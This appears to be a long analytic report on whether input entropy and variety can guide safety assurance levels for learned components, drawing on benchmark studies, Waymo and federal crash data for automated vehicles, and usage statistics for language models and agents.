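One copy of the model learns to predict the answer from an empty input, and another learns to predict it from the real input. For each test item, a copy's uncertainty is −log₂ of the probability it gives the right answer. If two answers are equally common, the copy without the input gives each a probability of 0.5, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the copy with the input gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, its uncertainty is 0.15 bits. The usable information is the difference, 0.85 bits.

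Researchers tested four language models on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model classifies the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. Ranking the models by usable information gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy. In each of three datasets, the items that the model BERT got right had on average 2.5 to 3 bits more usable information than those it got wrong.

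That last result is partly circular, because the measure is calculated from the probability the same model assigns to the right answer. Comparisons between models give stronger evidence. On SNLI, different models' scores for the same items had correlations above 0.8, so one model's results could help predict which items would be hard for another. On CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65.

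A component can be unsafe even when its inputs contain a lot of usable information. In a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, the text contained 0.72 bits of information that BERT could use. After Ethayarajh and colleagues removed everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.49 bits were left. A filter that relied on those words could do well on the test set and still miss abuse phrased politely.

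The main obstacle to using such a measure for grading is that developers need to know the assurance level before they build a component, but measuring usable information requires labelled data and two trained models. By then the developer can count the errors on the test set. Label sharpness requires only about 1,000 labelled images, less than a second of computing and no trained model. In Konz and Mazurowski's experiments, its correlation with the damage done by adversarial changes varied from 0.18 to 0.77, depending on the network and the strength of the attack. It also depends on a single pair of images, so one wrong label on a near-duplicate could make it very large. A developer could instead train a small model on a pilot sample, but would have to assume that the sample resembles later use and that the same inputs will be difficult for the final model.

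### From benchmark datasets to components in use

Few of these studies compare enough datasets to support a general rule. With five datasets, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to nearly 1. Konz and Mazurowski report hundreds of results, but these come from training six networks on different amounts of data from the same 11 datasets. Training more networks makes the result for each dataset more reliable but doesn't add new kinds of input.

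Differences between models can outweigh differences between datasets. In the test-diversity experiments by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, a small network, LeNet-1, misclassified 15.5% of MNIST digits. The best ImageNet classifier in Pope and colleagues' comparison misclassified 11.5% of its images, although it had 100 times as many classes and its images had more than three times the intrinsic dimension. An assessor who set requirements by input variety would have been stricter with the more accurate network.

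Wrong labels distort the comparison too. Several of the CoLA sentences that were hardest for BERT were mislabeled. If 1% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect component will appear to fail on 1% of inputs, which is 100 times a target failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Poor labels can therefore make a dataset look difficult, and they hide small differences between good components.

Benchmarks also measure average error, whereas a safety case is often about rare failures. The best MNIST result is 16 errors in 10,000 images, and even a perfect score on 10,000 random images would only support a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. Entropy and estimated intrinsic dimension are also averages, so a condition that occurs once in a million images hardly affects either. Two components could have the same input entropy, intrinsic dimension and benchmark accuracy even if one of them always failed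 in that condition.

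## Failure records of automated vehicles under different operating conditions

Automated driving comes closest to a field test of the entropy proposal. A company runs much the same software in several cities, and a US federal order requires it to report crashes. If varied inputs cause failures, its cars should crash more often per mile in the cities and conditions where inputs vary most.

### What the records contain

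Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has collected crash reports under its Standing General Order. A company must report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Until June 2025, almost any contact counted as a crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined the reports up to December 2024 on cars that can drive themselves without supervision. The 1,692 records described 977 incidents, because companies file updates and their contractors file duplicates. About a quarter of these incidents happened off public roads or under manual driving, or were not crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. Of the remaining 736, the researchers judged that 159 were crashes a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

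Federal crash records are easy to misread in other ways. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting "none" for 2021–2024 therefore returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Towing is a poor guide to severity because fleets recover any car that cannot resume driving itself. Tow trucks removed only the automated vehicle in 791 crashes, and the other party's vehicle in 159.

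Since 2014, California has required companies testing automated cars to report crashes, however slight the damage. It also collects reports of disengagements, in which the automation switches off or a test driver takes over. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites an analysis of data from 2014–2016 in which only 0.8% of disengagements led to a crash. A cautious test driver produces more disengagements than a bold one in the same car, and a driverless car has no test driver. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, consider miles driven and disengagement reports far from sufficient to judge risk.

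Neither set of crash reports includes the miles driven, which researchers need to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city, but most of its competitors publish little or nothing. Even for Waymo, researchers know how many crashes happened in the dark but not how many miles the cars drove in the dark.

### Waymo's crash rates in five cities

Waymo's latest figures, released on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, all on surface streets. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% lower than the human benchmark of 3.77. The benchmark covers everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most, and assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported.

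Waymo gives these rates by city. The 95% intervals below are exact Poisson intervals, which Waymo also uses, calculated from the number of crashes each rate implies (for example, 52 in Phoenix and 7 in Atlanta).

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Human benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 0.42–0.74 | 1.95 |
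| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 0.66–1.12 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 0.26–0.93 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 0.33–1.67 | 6.44 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 0.50–0.87 | 6.71 |

The human rate is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's highest rate is only 1.7 times its lowest, and chance would produce a spread at least that wide about one time in five if its true rate were the same everywhere. The rank correlation between the human and Waymo rates is 0.1, so the streets most dangerous for human drivers are not noticeably more dangerous for Waymo.

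That is some evidence against a strong effect of the environment, but a human crash rate doesn't measure how varied an environment is. Speeding and drunk driving can make a simple road dangerous. The order of the cities also depends on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 4.63 police-reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.40 in San Francisco, while Waymo's benchmark puts San Francisco higher. They counted crashes across whole urban areas, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark follows the routes its own cars drive. Arizona also counts crashes that cause at least $300 in damage, while California's threshold is $1,000.

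Their study is independent of Waymo and includes all police-reportable crashes, but it covers far fewer miles. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, and human drivers had about 900,000 in 222 billion. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25–0.40). It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with any rate from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Austin now has 21 million miles and the lowest injury-crash rate of the five cities.

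A small sample can also make a system look safer than it is. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta. At the human rate, 8.6 million miles would produce about 1.9 such crashes on average, and would produce none about 15% of the time. By the zero-failure bound, Waymo's true rate there could still be higher than the human rate.

Waymo's operating domain has grown without a visible rise in its crash rate. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety performance stayed consistent as it expanded to airports and Atlanta. The reduction in injury crashes relative to the human benchmark was 82% both in December 2025, at 170 million miles, and in June 2026. These figures are cumulative, so most of the miles in the later one were already in the earlier one. Still, if the benchmark stayed the same, the rounded figures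 imply a reduction of about 80–84% over the newer 100 million miles.

These results do not cover the hardest extensions of the operating conditions. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues also left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate during their study.

### Which crashes remain

If complicated situations caused most failures, Waymo's remaining crashes should be concentrated at junctions, where a car has to deal with traffic from several directions. They are not:

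| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear collisions, the simplest type geometrically, make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. In most of them, another driver hits the Waymo car. In Teoh and colleagues' count of two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's rate of hitting the car in front was 0.09 times the human rate (0.02–0.37), and its rate of being hit from behind was 0.60 times the human rate (0.35–1.03). Jang found the same pattern across all US operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle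 about once for every eight times they were hit.

Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, found that rear-end collisions were already the most frequent type in 2014–2017, usually with a conventional car hitting the automated one from behind. Automated cars averaged 42,017 miles between crashes in that period and conventional cars about 500,000, though the reporting rules for automated cars were much stricter.

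Most of these crashes therefore provide little evidence about the learned components. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was or may have been the main contributor to 10 of its 64 crashes. Unnecessary abrupt stops could have caused some of the rear-end collisions, and the reports may not show this. Ten crashes in 50 million miles are far too few to break down by weather, light and road layout.

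### Dawn, dusk and turning

The best-known evidence that failures cluster in particular conditions comes from Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. They matched each of 548 crashes of automated cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars at the same or a similar place, day of the week and time of day. They then asked which features were more common on the automated side:

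| Condition | Odds ratio, automated against human | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55–10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42–2.78 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20–0.58 |
| Going straight ahead | 0.30 | 0.18–0.50 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that low sun and shadows interfere with the sensors, and that turning requires more awareness of other traffic. However, the analysis included only cars that had crashed, so the odds ratios compare the mix of crashes rather than the risk per mile. If automation prevented 90% of crashes in daylight and 50% at dusk, the odds ratio for dusk would be 5, even though the automated car would be safer at both times.

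The dusk result is also based on few crashes. In the full dataset, which includes cars with driver assistance, dawn and dusk account for 3.5% of automated vehicles' crashes and 4.9% of human drivers'. If the share is similar among the 548 matched crashes, about 19 of them happened at dawn or dusk. Because the matching already controls for the time of day, some of the difference could come from how a company and a police officer describe the same lighting.

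Newer data suggest the opposite about turning. Jang compared 576 driverless crashes from 2021–2024 with a national sample of police-reported ones, using a language model to sort the companies' written accounts by crash type. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers. The model's labels were right only 74% of the time overall, and nobody could check its accuracy on this type of crash. Jang does not consider the two studies directly comparable, partly because the older one covers all kinds of turns.

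Taken at face value, the odds ratios do not support a grade based on variety. Rain adds cells to the operating domain just as dusk does, but the ratio for rain is well below 1. An entropy score would count both as added variety, so an engineer could not use it to decide which one to worry about.

Other clusters are equally hard to interpret without knowing the miles driven in each condition. Waymo had 41% of its police-reportable crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, but robotaxis may do more of their driving at night. He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, studied crash severity in California and emergency braking by Chinese robotaxis. Their risk factors include adverse environments, but also weekdays and roads with several lanes, both of which probably have more traffic.

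### Why a harder domain may not show more crashes

A developer chooses when to enter a new city. Suppose its cars would crash four times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and the company delays launching there until it has eliminated the difference. The public record will then show equal crash rates, although San Francisco needed much more work. Equal crash rates across cities are therefore compatible with the idea that varied inputs make assurance harder. They are evidence only against the idea that cars already cleared for service fail much more often where inputs are varied.

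The software also changes while the miles accumulate. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because separating them by release would weaken the statistics. Teoh and colleagues recorded 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, while Waymo was expanding in Los Angeles and starting in Austin. The drop is small enough that it could be due to chance. If it is real, better software may have more than offset the effect of harder streets.

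Human help keeps some failures out of crash records. A Waymo car can request information from a remote worker in an unusual situation, and the company says this is part of the reason it has been able to grow safely. Another sensor or the next camera image can also correct a detector's mistake. Crashes therefore depend on the whole system and the people around it, and a component's error rate could double without causing more crashes.

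Injury figures for driverless cars are hard to interpret because nearly half of Waymo's driverless cars in police-reportable crashes had nobody on board, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between crashes of driverless and human-driven cars. Waymo replies that its reduction in airbag deployments, which do not depend on occupants, is just as large. But injury figures could still make a city look safer than it is if the cars there run empty more often.

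The surviving companies may not be typical either. Cruise drove many of the same San Francisco streets until October 2023, when it stopped driverless operation after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's car may have been the main contributor in 9 of 41 driverless crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the study lacks the Cruise mileage needed to calculate a rate.

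### Scores for the complexity of a scene

Researchers have devised several scores for how complicated a traffic situation is. *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2020) adds up attributes such as the time gaps to other vehicles and the area hidden from view, and takes the highest value reached during the scenario. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues, 2021) works out the safe paths open to the car at each moment and scores how hard it is to avoid an accident. Its scores agreed well with human intuition. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) combines scene complexity with how well the training data cover a situation, on the grounds that a complex situation takes more practice to learn.

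No published study appears to have compared such a score, or an entropy, with automated vehicles' crashes or disengagements. The nearest work on complexity concerns human drivers. *The Context of Crash Occurrence* (Wang, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rate the complexity of scenes in 10,407 video frames from drives in Massachusetts, then predicted whether the surrounding area had a low, medium or high density of past crashes. Features learned from the complexity ratings raised the accuracy from 88% to 90%. The gain is small, and the study measured crashes per area rather than per mile driven, so a busy road scores high even if each driver on it is fairly safe.

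For automated cars, the closest attempt uses the similarity between cities. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) aimed to help insurers price liability in a city where a company has not yet driven. A network condenses the road layout, population, land use and human crash history of each small map area into 32 numbers. Averaging these over a city gives a profile that can be compared with those of other cities. San Francisco and Boston score 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical.

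Jang tested whether assuming that similar cities have similar crash rates improves predictions, using 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026. The model was fitted to three cities and used to predict the fourth. The total prediction score, where closer to zero is better, was −133.2 when all cities shared one rate and −28.2 when each city could have its own. Requiring similar cities to have similar rates did not help, with a score of −30.2. None of six features, including rain and the density of intersections, had an effect that stood out from the noise, which is unsurprising with only four cities. In simulations where similarity did govern crash rates, the test needed about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of detecting that the model's measure of similarity was better than a simpler one.

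Cities appear to differ on the first of these scores, which counts minor crashes. Jang's rates run from 2.9 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. But Jang had to estimate the miles, and divided them by each city's share of all Waymo driving up to December 2025, which favours Phoenix, the oldest market. Waymo's later totals imply that Austin's miles roughly doubled in the first half of 2026. Dividing Jang's miles in the proportions of those six months gives rates of 4.5 in Phoenix, 5.0 in Los Angeles, 5.7 in Austin and 7.0 in San Francisco. This shrinks the spread from 3.5-fold to about 1.5-fold, though denser streets may still bring more minor collisions, whoever causes them.

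### Data that would permit the test

Finding out whether automated vehicles fail more often in varied conditions does not require the comparison with human drivers that takes up most of the effort in these studies. Waymo explains that it cannot adjust its benchmark for the time of day because nobody has human mileage by hour. To answer this question about its own cars, it needs only their mileage, which they record in detail.

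A developer would have to fix the list of cells and the complexity score before looking at any failures. It would then count miles and failures in each cell, separately for each software release. To keep its choice of when to enter a city from affecting the comparison, it could run a single release on recordings from every city, including those where it is not yet ready to carry passengers. It would also have to count the component's errors, such as pedestrians missed in a random sample of hand-checked scenes, along with requests for remote help.

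Crashes alone are too rare to test whether automated vehicles fail more often in varied conditions. Suppose a developer splits its miles evenly between simple and varied conditions, and the crash rate is 50% higher in the varied half. The developer would need about 200 crashes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo has had about 180 injury crashes, but if it was possibly the main contributor to only ten in 50 million miles, it would have to drive a billion miles to record 200 of that kind. Component errors are presumably far more common, so a study of them could be much shorter, but the developers hold the recordings it would need.

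## Estimating the input space of an open-ended language model

The developer of an automated car can list road conditions, if imperfectly, and count the miles driven in each. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose language model, because people type whatever they like into it, from a request for a birthday poem to a question about chest pain.

"Input space" could refer to the strings of text a model can accept, the prompts people send it, or the tasks they want done. Estimates for the same model could range from about 2 bits to more than 16 million bits, depending on which of these an engineer measures.

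### All the strings a model can accept

A language model's design fixes how many different tokens exist and how many fit into one input. Suppose there are 100,000 possible tokens and an input can hold 1 million of them. The number of full-length inputs is then 100,000 to the power 1,000,000, and identifying one of them takes

1,000,000 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 million bits.

This calculation is exact and needs no data about users, but it counts every possible string, and almost all of them are gibberish that nobody will ever send. The figure is the same whether a hospital or a games company runs the model, and it doubles if the developer doubles the maximum length. An operator could cut the figure to 1,661 bits by limiting inputs to 100 tokens, but that would still allow most dangerous questions, which are shorter than the limit.

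### The prompts that people send

To calculate input entropy, an engineer needs the probability of each prompt in actual use. A language model can estimate this because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability of 1/8, the log-loss for that token is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The prompt's log-loss is the sum over all its tokens, so a prompt of 100 tokens with an average of 3 bits each has a log-loss of 300 bits.

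Averaged over a random sample of prompts, the log-loss estimates

entropy of the prompts + a penalty for the model's wrong probabilities.

The penalty is never negative, so the average log-loss estimates an upper bound on the entropy. The estimate can be too low if the sampled prompts were in the model's training data, because the model may have memorized them.

An entropy of 300 bits corresponds to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ equally likely prompts, but nobody knows how much of the 300 is a penalty for the model's imperfect predictions. A better model that needed only 2.5 bits per token would lower the bound to 250 bits, which divides the number of equally likely prompts by about 10¹⁵ even though the users have not changed. A regulator could require every assessor to use the same reference model, but that model would predict some languages better than others. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption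 has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English. Their prompts could get a higher rating only because the reference model predicts their language poorly.

Prompt length has an even larger effect. At 3 bits per token, a request to summarise a 10,000-token contract adds about 30,000 bits, while a ten-token question from someone with chest pain about whether to take an aspirin adds about 30. If 1% of an assistant's prompts contain such a contract and the rest have 100 tokens, the contracts raise the average from 300 bits to 597.

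A simpler method is to count how often each prompt occurs and put those frequencies into the entropy formula. For a sample of N prompts, the result cannot exceed log₂ N bits, which it reaches when every prompt is different. This limit is about 19.9 bits for a million prompts and 29.9 for a billion. If no prompt repeated, a million recipe requests and a million legal questions would both score 19.9 bits, so the score would reflect only the sample size.

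The absence of repeats is more informative. A million prompts form about 500 billion pairs, so if the prompts are a random sample and no two match, the entropy is at least about 35 bits, with 95% confidence. The entropy estimate for the same collection could still be anywhere from 35 to 300 bits.

Researchers need the text of the prompts to calculate log-loss, but developers mostly publish summaries. WildChat-4.8M is one public source of text, and *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used it to study 37,845 conversations. WildChat's creators offered free access to chatbots between April 2023 and July 2025 to people who agreed to share their transcripts. People with confidential questions probably went elsewhere. The released non-toxic version also leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, which a safety engineer might want to examine first.

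### Sorting prompts into tasks

"Write a poem for my sister's 40th" and "I need a birthday verse for Mum" are different prompts for much the same task. Grouping such prompts makes the space small enough to count. An analyst can sort them into categories written in advance or use a clustering program to find the groups. The program turns each conversation into a list of numbers, so that conversations with similar meanings lie close together, and then groups those that are close. The March *Economic Index* report from Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, mentions a cluster of requests for financial analysis, valuation and modelling of specific companies.

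As with cells, the entropy depends on how finely the analyst divides the conversations. A million conversations have an entropy of 10 bits when grouped into clusters of 1,000 conversations each, and 16.6 bits when grouped into clusters of ten. A single cluster gives zero bits, and one cluster per conversation gives 19.9 again.

For safety, the best clusters would separate inputs the model handles well from inputs it gets wrong. Clustering by meaning does not do this reliably. A question about an adult's painkiller dose and the same question about a toddler would probably share a cluster, even if the model answered only one of them correctly.

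The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation belongs to a new cluster also depends on the size of the clusters. If 2,000 clusters in a million conversations contain only one conversation each, the estimate is about 0.2%. It is 100% with one cluster per conversation and zero with a few broad topics. The analyst also has to fix the rule for what counts as new before looking at the data, and a program that redraws all its clusters whenever conversations arrive has no such rule.

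A fixed list has the opposite problem, because it can hide new kinds of use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 202,590 conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A program that identified topics without a list found local needs, including religion, earning money online and self-reflection. A fixed list folds these into generic categories. Only 1,252 people donated the conversations, about 162 each, so the sample contains less information about rare uses than its size suggests.

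### What the large usage studies count

OpenAI's latest data, released on 26 October, cover 1 million messages a month from individual ChatGPT accounts. A language model gives each message one of 23 labels, which OpenAI groups into seven topics. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines these files. Anthropic matches conversations to O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses conversations that a panel of Americans agreed to share, and a language model picks the main subject of each from a list of 28.

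| Data | Sample | Categories | Highest possible entropy | Concentration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, in Rijo | 1 million messages a month, July 2024 to September 2026 | 7 topics | 2.8 bits | Largest topic (practical guidance): 28.1% in September 2026 |
| Rutgers University | 3.4 million conversations, July 2025 to June 2026 | 28 subjects | 4.8 bits | Largest subject (health): 10.2% |
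| Anthropic | 1 million conversations, February 2026 | About 3,000 work tasks | 11.6 bits | Ten most common tasks: 19% on the consumer product, 33% on the developer interface |

The number of tasks in the last row comes from an earlier sample, in which Anthropic saw just over 3,000. The highest possible entropy differs between rows only because some organisations divide their lists more finely than others. OpenAI also has a list of 53 capabilities (5.7 bits) and a list of 165 work activities (7.4 bits), which appears in *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026).

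Published figures are often consistent with a wide range of entropies. In Anthropic's earlier sample, from November 2025, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations. With 3,000 tasks, the entropy could be anywhere from 5.4 to 10.4 bits, equivalent to between 42 and 1,300 equally likely tasks.

Entropy can also stay much the same while use changes substantially. Between July 2024 and September 2026, writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4% of ChatGPT messages, and help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Requests for images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. Rijo's summary leaves out the shares of three of the seven topics, but whatever they were, the entropy of the seven was between 2.0 and 2.4 bits at the start and between 2.0 and 2.6 at the end. A safety engineer would want to know about the rise in image requests, which the entropy figure would hardly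 show.

A topic's measured share also depends on the labelling rule. Health is the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations in the Rutgers panel, but a classifier that checked every conversation for health content, including emotional support, found it in 22%. Comparisons between companies are harder still. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each used a different language model to classify conversations and report the results at different levels of detail.

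Rare uses are the hardest to study from outside. In the first version of its data, OpenAI added random noise and merged rare work activities into an "other" category, partly to protect privacy. This is sensible for users, but it removes the categories a safety engineer may care about most and the counts that the Good–Turing estimate needs.

The profile also changes with the day of the week and the time of year. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The March report used a single week of data from February, so it could not have shown that peak. An assessor estimating the operational profile of a tax assistant would need at least a year of data.

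All of these samples leave out large areas of use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that its figures probably under-represent business and technical uses, because they exclude enterprise accounts and the company's agent, Codex. *State of AI* (2026) covers 100 trillion tokens of traffic, but all of it passed through one platform, OpenRouter. It excludes models that companies run on their own computers.

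### When the model's actions change its inputs

An agent is a language model that can act for its user, for instance by searching the web, opening files and running commands. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers and their co-authors, reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

Most of what an agent reads may come from sources other than its user. If someone asks an agent to book the cheapest train to Lyon, the model reads that one sentence, then search results, timetables, error messages and perhaps an offer from a ticket seller's own agent. According to Anthropic's June report, the median ordinary chat in which someone writes a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, has a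 single human prompt. Measuring only human prompts would make the input seem simpler because it would leave out everything the agent reads from other sources.

To measure the whole session, an engineer would have to add up

entropy of the request + entropy of each later input, given everything before it.

Every term after the first depends on what the model does. If a page has eight links to different fixed pages, the next input adds no entropy when the agent always opens the top link, and 3 bits when it picks a link at random. Failure can also keep entropy low, because an agent that keeps repeating a failed command receives the same error message every time.

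An agent's operational profile depends partly on the model inside it. If you replace the network in a camera that inspects welds, the profile stays the same because the welds do. But a new model in an agent changes which inputs the agent receives, as well as which ones it gets wrong, so a log from the old model is an uncertain guide to the new one, even if users send exactly the same requests.

Agents also make tasks harder to count. Claude Code splits programming work into smaller calls to the model, and Anthropic's classifier labels these as distinct tasks. Redesigning Claude Code could therefore change the apparent variety of use even if people's requests stayed the same.

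Some inputs come from people who want the agent to fail. For example, they can hide instructions in a web page, a technique called prompt injection. Past frequencies are a poor guide to how common such attacks will be, because an untried attack does not appear in any log and could become common within days of someone publishing it.

Messages from other agents add another difficulty. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which other agents send fragments of true information, chosen so that the receiving agent draws a false conclusion. No single message has to be malicious, so an engineer who sorted the messages one by one into safe and unsafe cells could find nothing wrong.

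### An operating domain for each application

A developer can impose a boundary on a model's inputs even if nobody can find a natural one. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written in March 2023 for the security company Trail of Bits, proposes doing this by extending the concept of an operating domain from automated cars to AI in general. Khlaaf argues that without a defined operating domain, the risks of general-purpose models are intractable to evaluate because the models have too many possible applications.

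The proposed domain has five categories:

- the application, such as law or human health
- the people involved, including users, data labellers and anyone the model makes judgements about
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as race, age or disability
- assets, such as data, money and computing power

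Assessors take one intended use at a time and look for hazards that arise from combinations of the categories. In Khlaaf's example of a network that classifies skin cancer, they combine "human health", "training data" and "race" to identify the hazard that the training data contain too few images of darker skin, so the network mistakes a cancer for a benign mark. They then rate the severity and likelihood of each hazard.

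This is a good way to find hazards that a model's average accuracy would hide, but it does not supply the cells for an entropy calculation. The 17 sample applications and 19 protected characteristics alone form 323 pairs. Most of the categories describe who could be harmed and how, so an engineer could not use them to sort a log of prompts. Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihoods outside the paper's scope.

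Bensalem and colleagues draw the boundary around the state of the world instead. In their position paper, published in May 2026, the operating domain is the set of world states in which someone has certified the agent to act. It covers physical conditions, what the sensors can perceive, context such as the time of day, authorisation, and social rules such as privacy. The agent's plan has to pass three separate checks:

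1. Before the agent observes anything, a user layer compares the plan with the user's instructions, the rules and ethical limits.
2. An operational layer checks whether the current situation is inside the operating domain. It also decides how much freedom the agent gets, which tools it may use and how long it may continue before another check.
3. While the agent acts, a functional layer keeps its movements within safe limits.

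Their example is a care robot told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock and bring water if someone needs it. The user layer would reject a plan that left out the water or entered a room during rest hours. The operational layer blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there, and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps in front of it.

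An engineer who uses this design does not need to list every prompt or know how often each occurs. The software only has to decide whether the present situation is allowed. If each layer does its job 99% of the time, the whole system is safe at least 97% of the time, even if the layers' failures are related:

0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97

A failure rate of 3% of demands falls within SIL 1, the lowest integrity level, so a use that requires a higher level would need much more reliable layers.

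The design also works better for a robot than for an agent that deals only in text, because a sensor can measure the light in a corridor but no instrument measures how far apart two requests are in meaning. Bensalem and colleagues concede that nobody has yet adapted their distance measure to the meanings that language models handle. Their framework also covers only single agents. They suggest that a multi-agent version would need another layer to trace each instruction back to a verified person.

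Developers could object to both proposals because they release general-purpose models before anyone knows what people will use them for. Even a user's job is a poor guide to what they will ask. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) examined more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users and found that, of those tied to a specific occupation, 43.5% concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. Accountants could still ask a model for legal advice even if its domain were written for them.

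Assurance can cover a specific application of a general-purpose model. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for "generic" vehicles. A company that uses a general-purpose model to draft hospital discharge letters can specify which records the model receives, what language they are in, and which doctor checks the result. The company can then assess that use, even if the model's developer never considered it.

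I find this reply convincing for discharge letters but much less so for a consumer chatbot, which is itself an application. Its operator could declare medical questions out of scope, but at least one in ten conversations in the Rutgers panel was about health. The reply also doesn't cover models with dangerous capabilities. Those capabilities matter whatever the intended application, and developers already set separate security levels for them.

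Even a narrow application needs a way to enforce its boundary. For a text box, this is usually a filter, which may itself be a learned component that makes errors. Suppose 10% of requests are outside the operating domain, and the filter accepts 1% of those and all requests inside it. About 1 in 900 accepted requests would then be outside the domain. If the model failed on all of them, its failure rate would be more than ten times a target of 1 in 10,000.

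### Telling two deployments apart

An entropy figure would be useful for setting assurance levels if it could separate deployments that deserve different levels. A recipe assistant's prompts might have an estimated entropy of 300 bits, while an insulin adviser accepts only one of 400 blood sugar readings and one of 200 meal sizes. The adviser has 80,000 possible inputs, so its input entropy is at most 16.3 bits. A grade based on entropy would be stricter for the recipe assistant, even though bad insulin advice could do more harm.

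A fairer comparison holds the hazard constant. Suppose two hospitals use a model to decide how urgently patients need to see a doctor. At the first, patients answer ten yes-or-no questions, which gives 1,024 possible inputs, and doctors could check the model's answer to every one. At the second, patients describe their symptoms in their own words. The second hospital has more to do before it can trust the system because nobody can check every input, and that is obvious without calculating the entropy.

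If both hospitals accept free text, the entropy estimate is of little use. Estimates of 300 bits at one and 330 at the other might differ just because the second hospital's patients write ten more tokens on average. Replacing the reference model with a better one could change both estimates by more than 30 bits.

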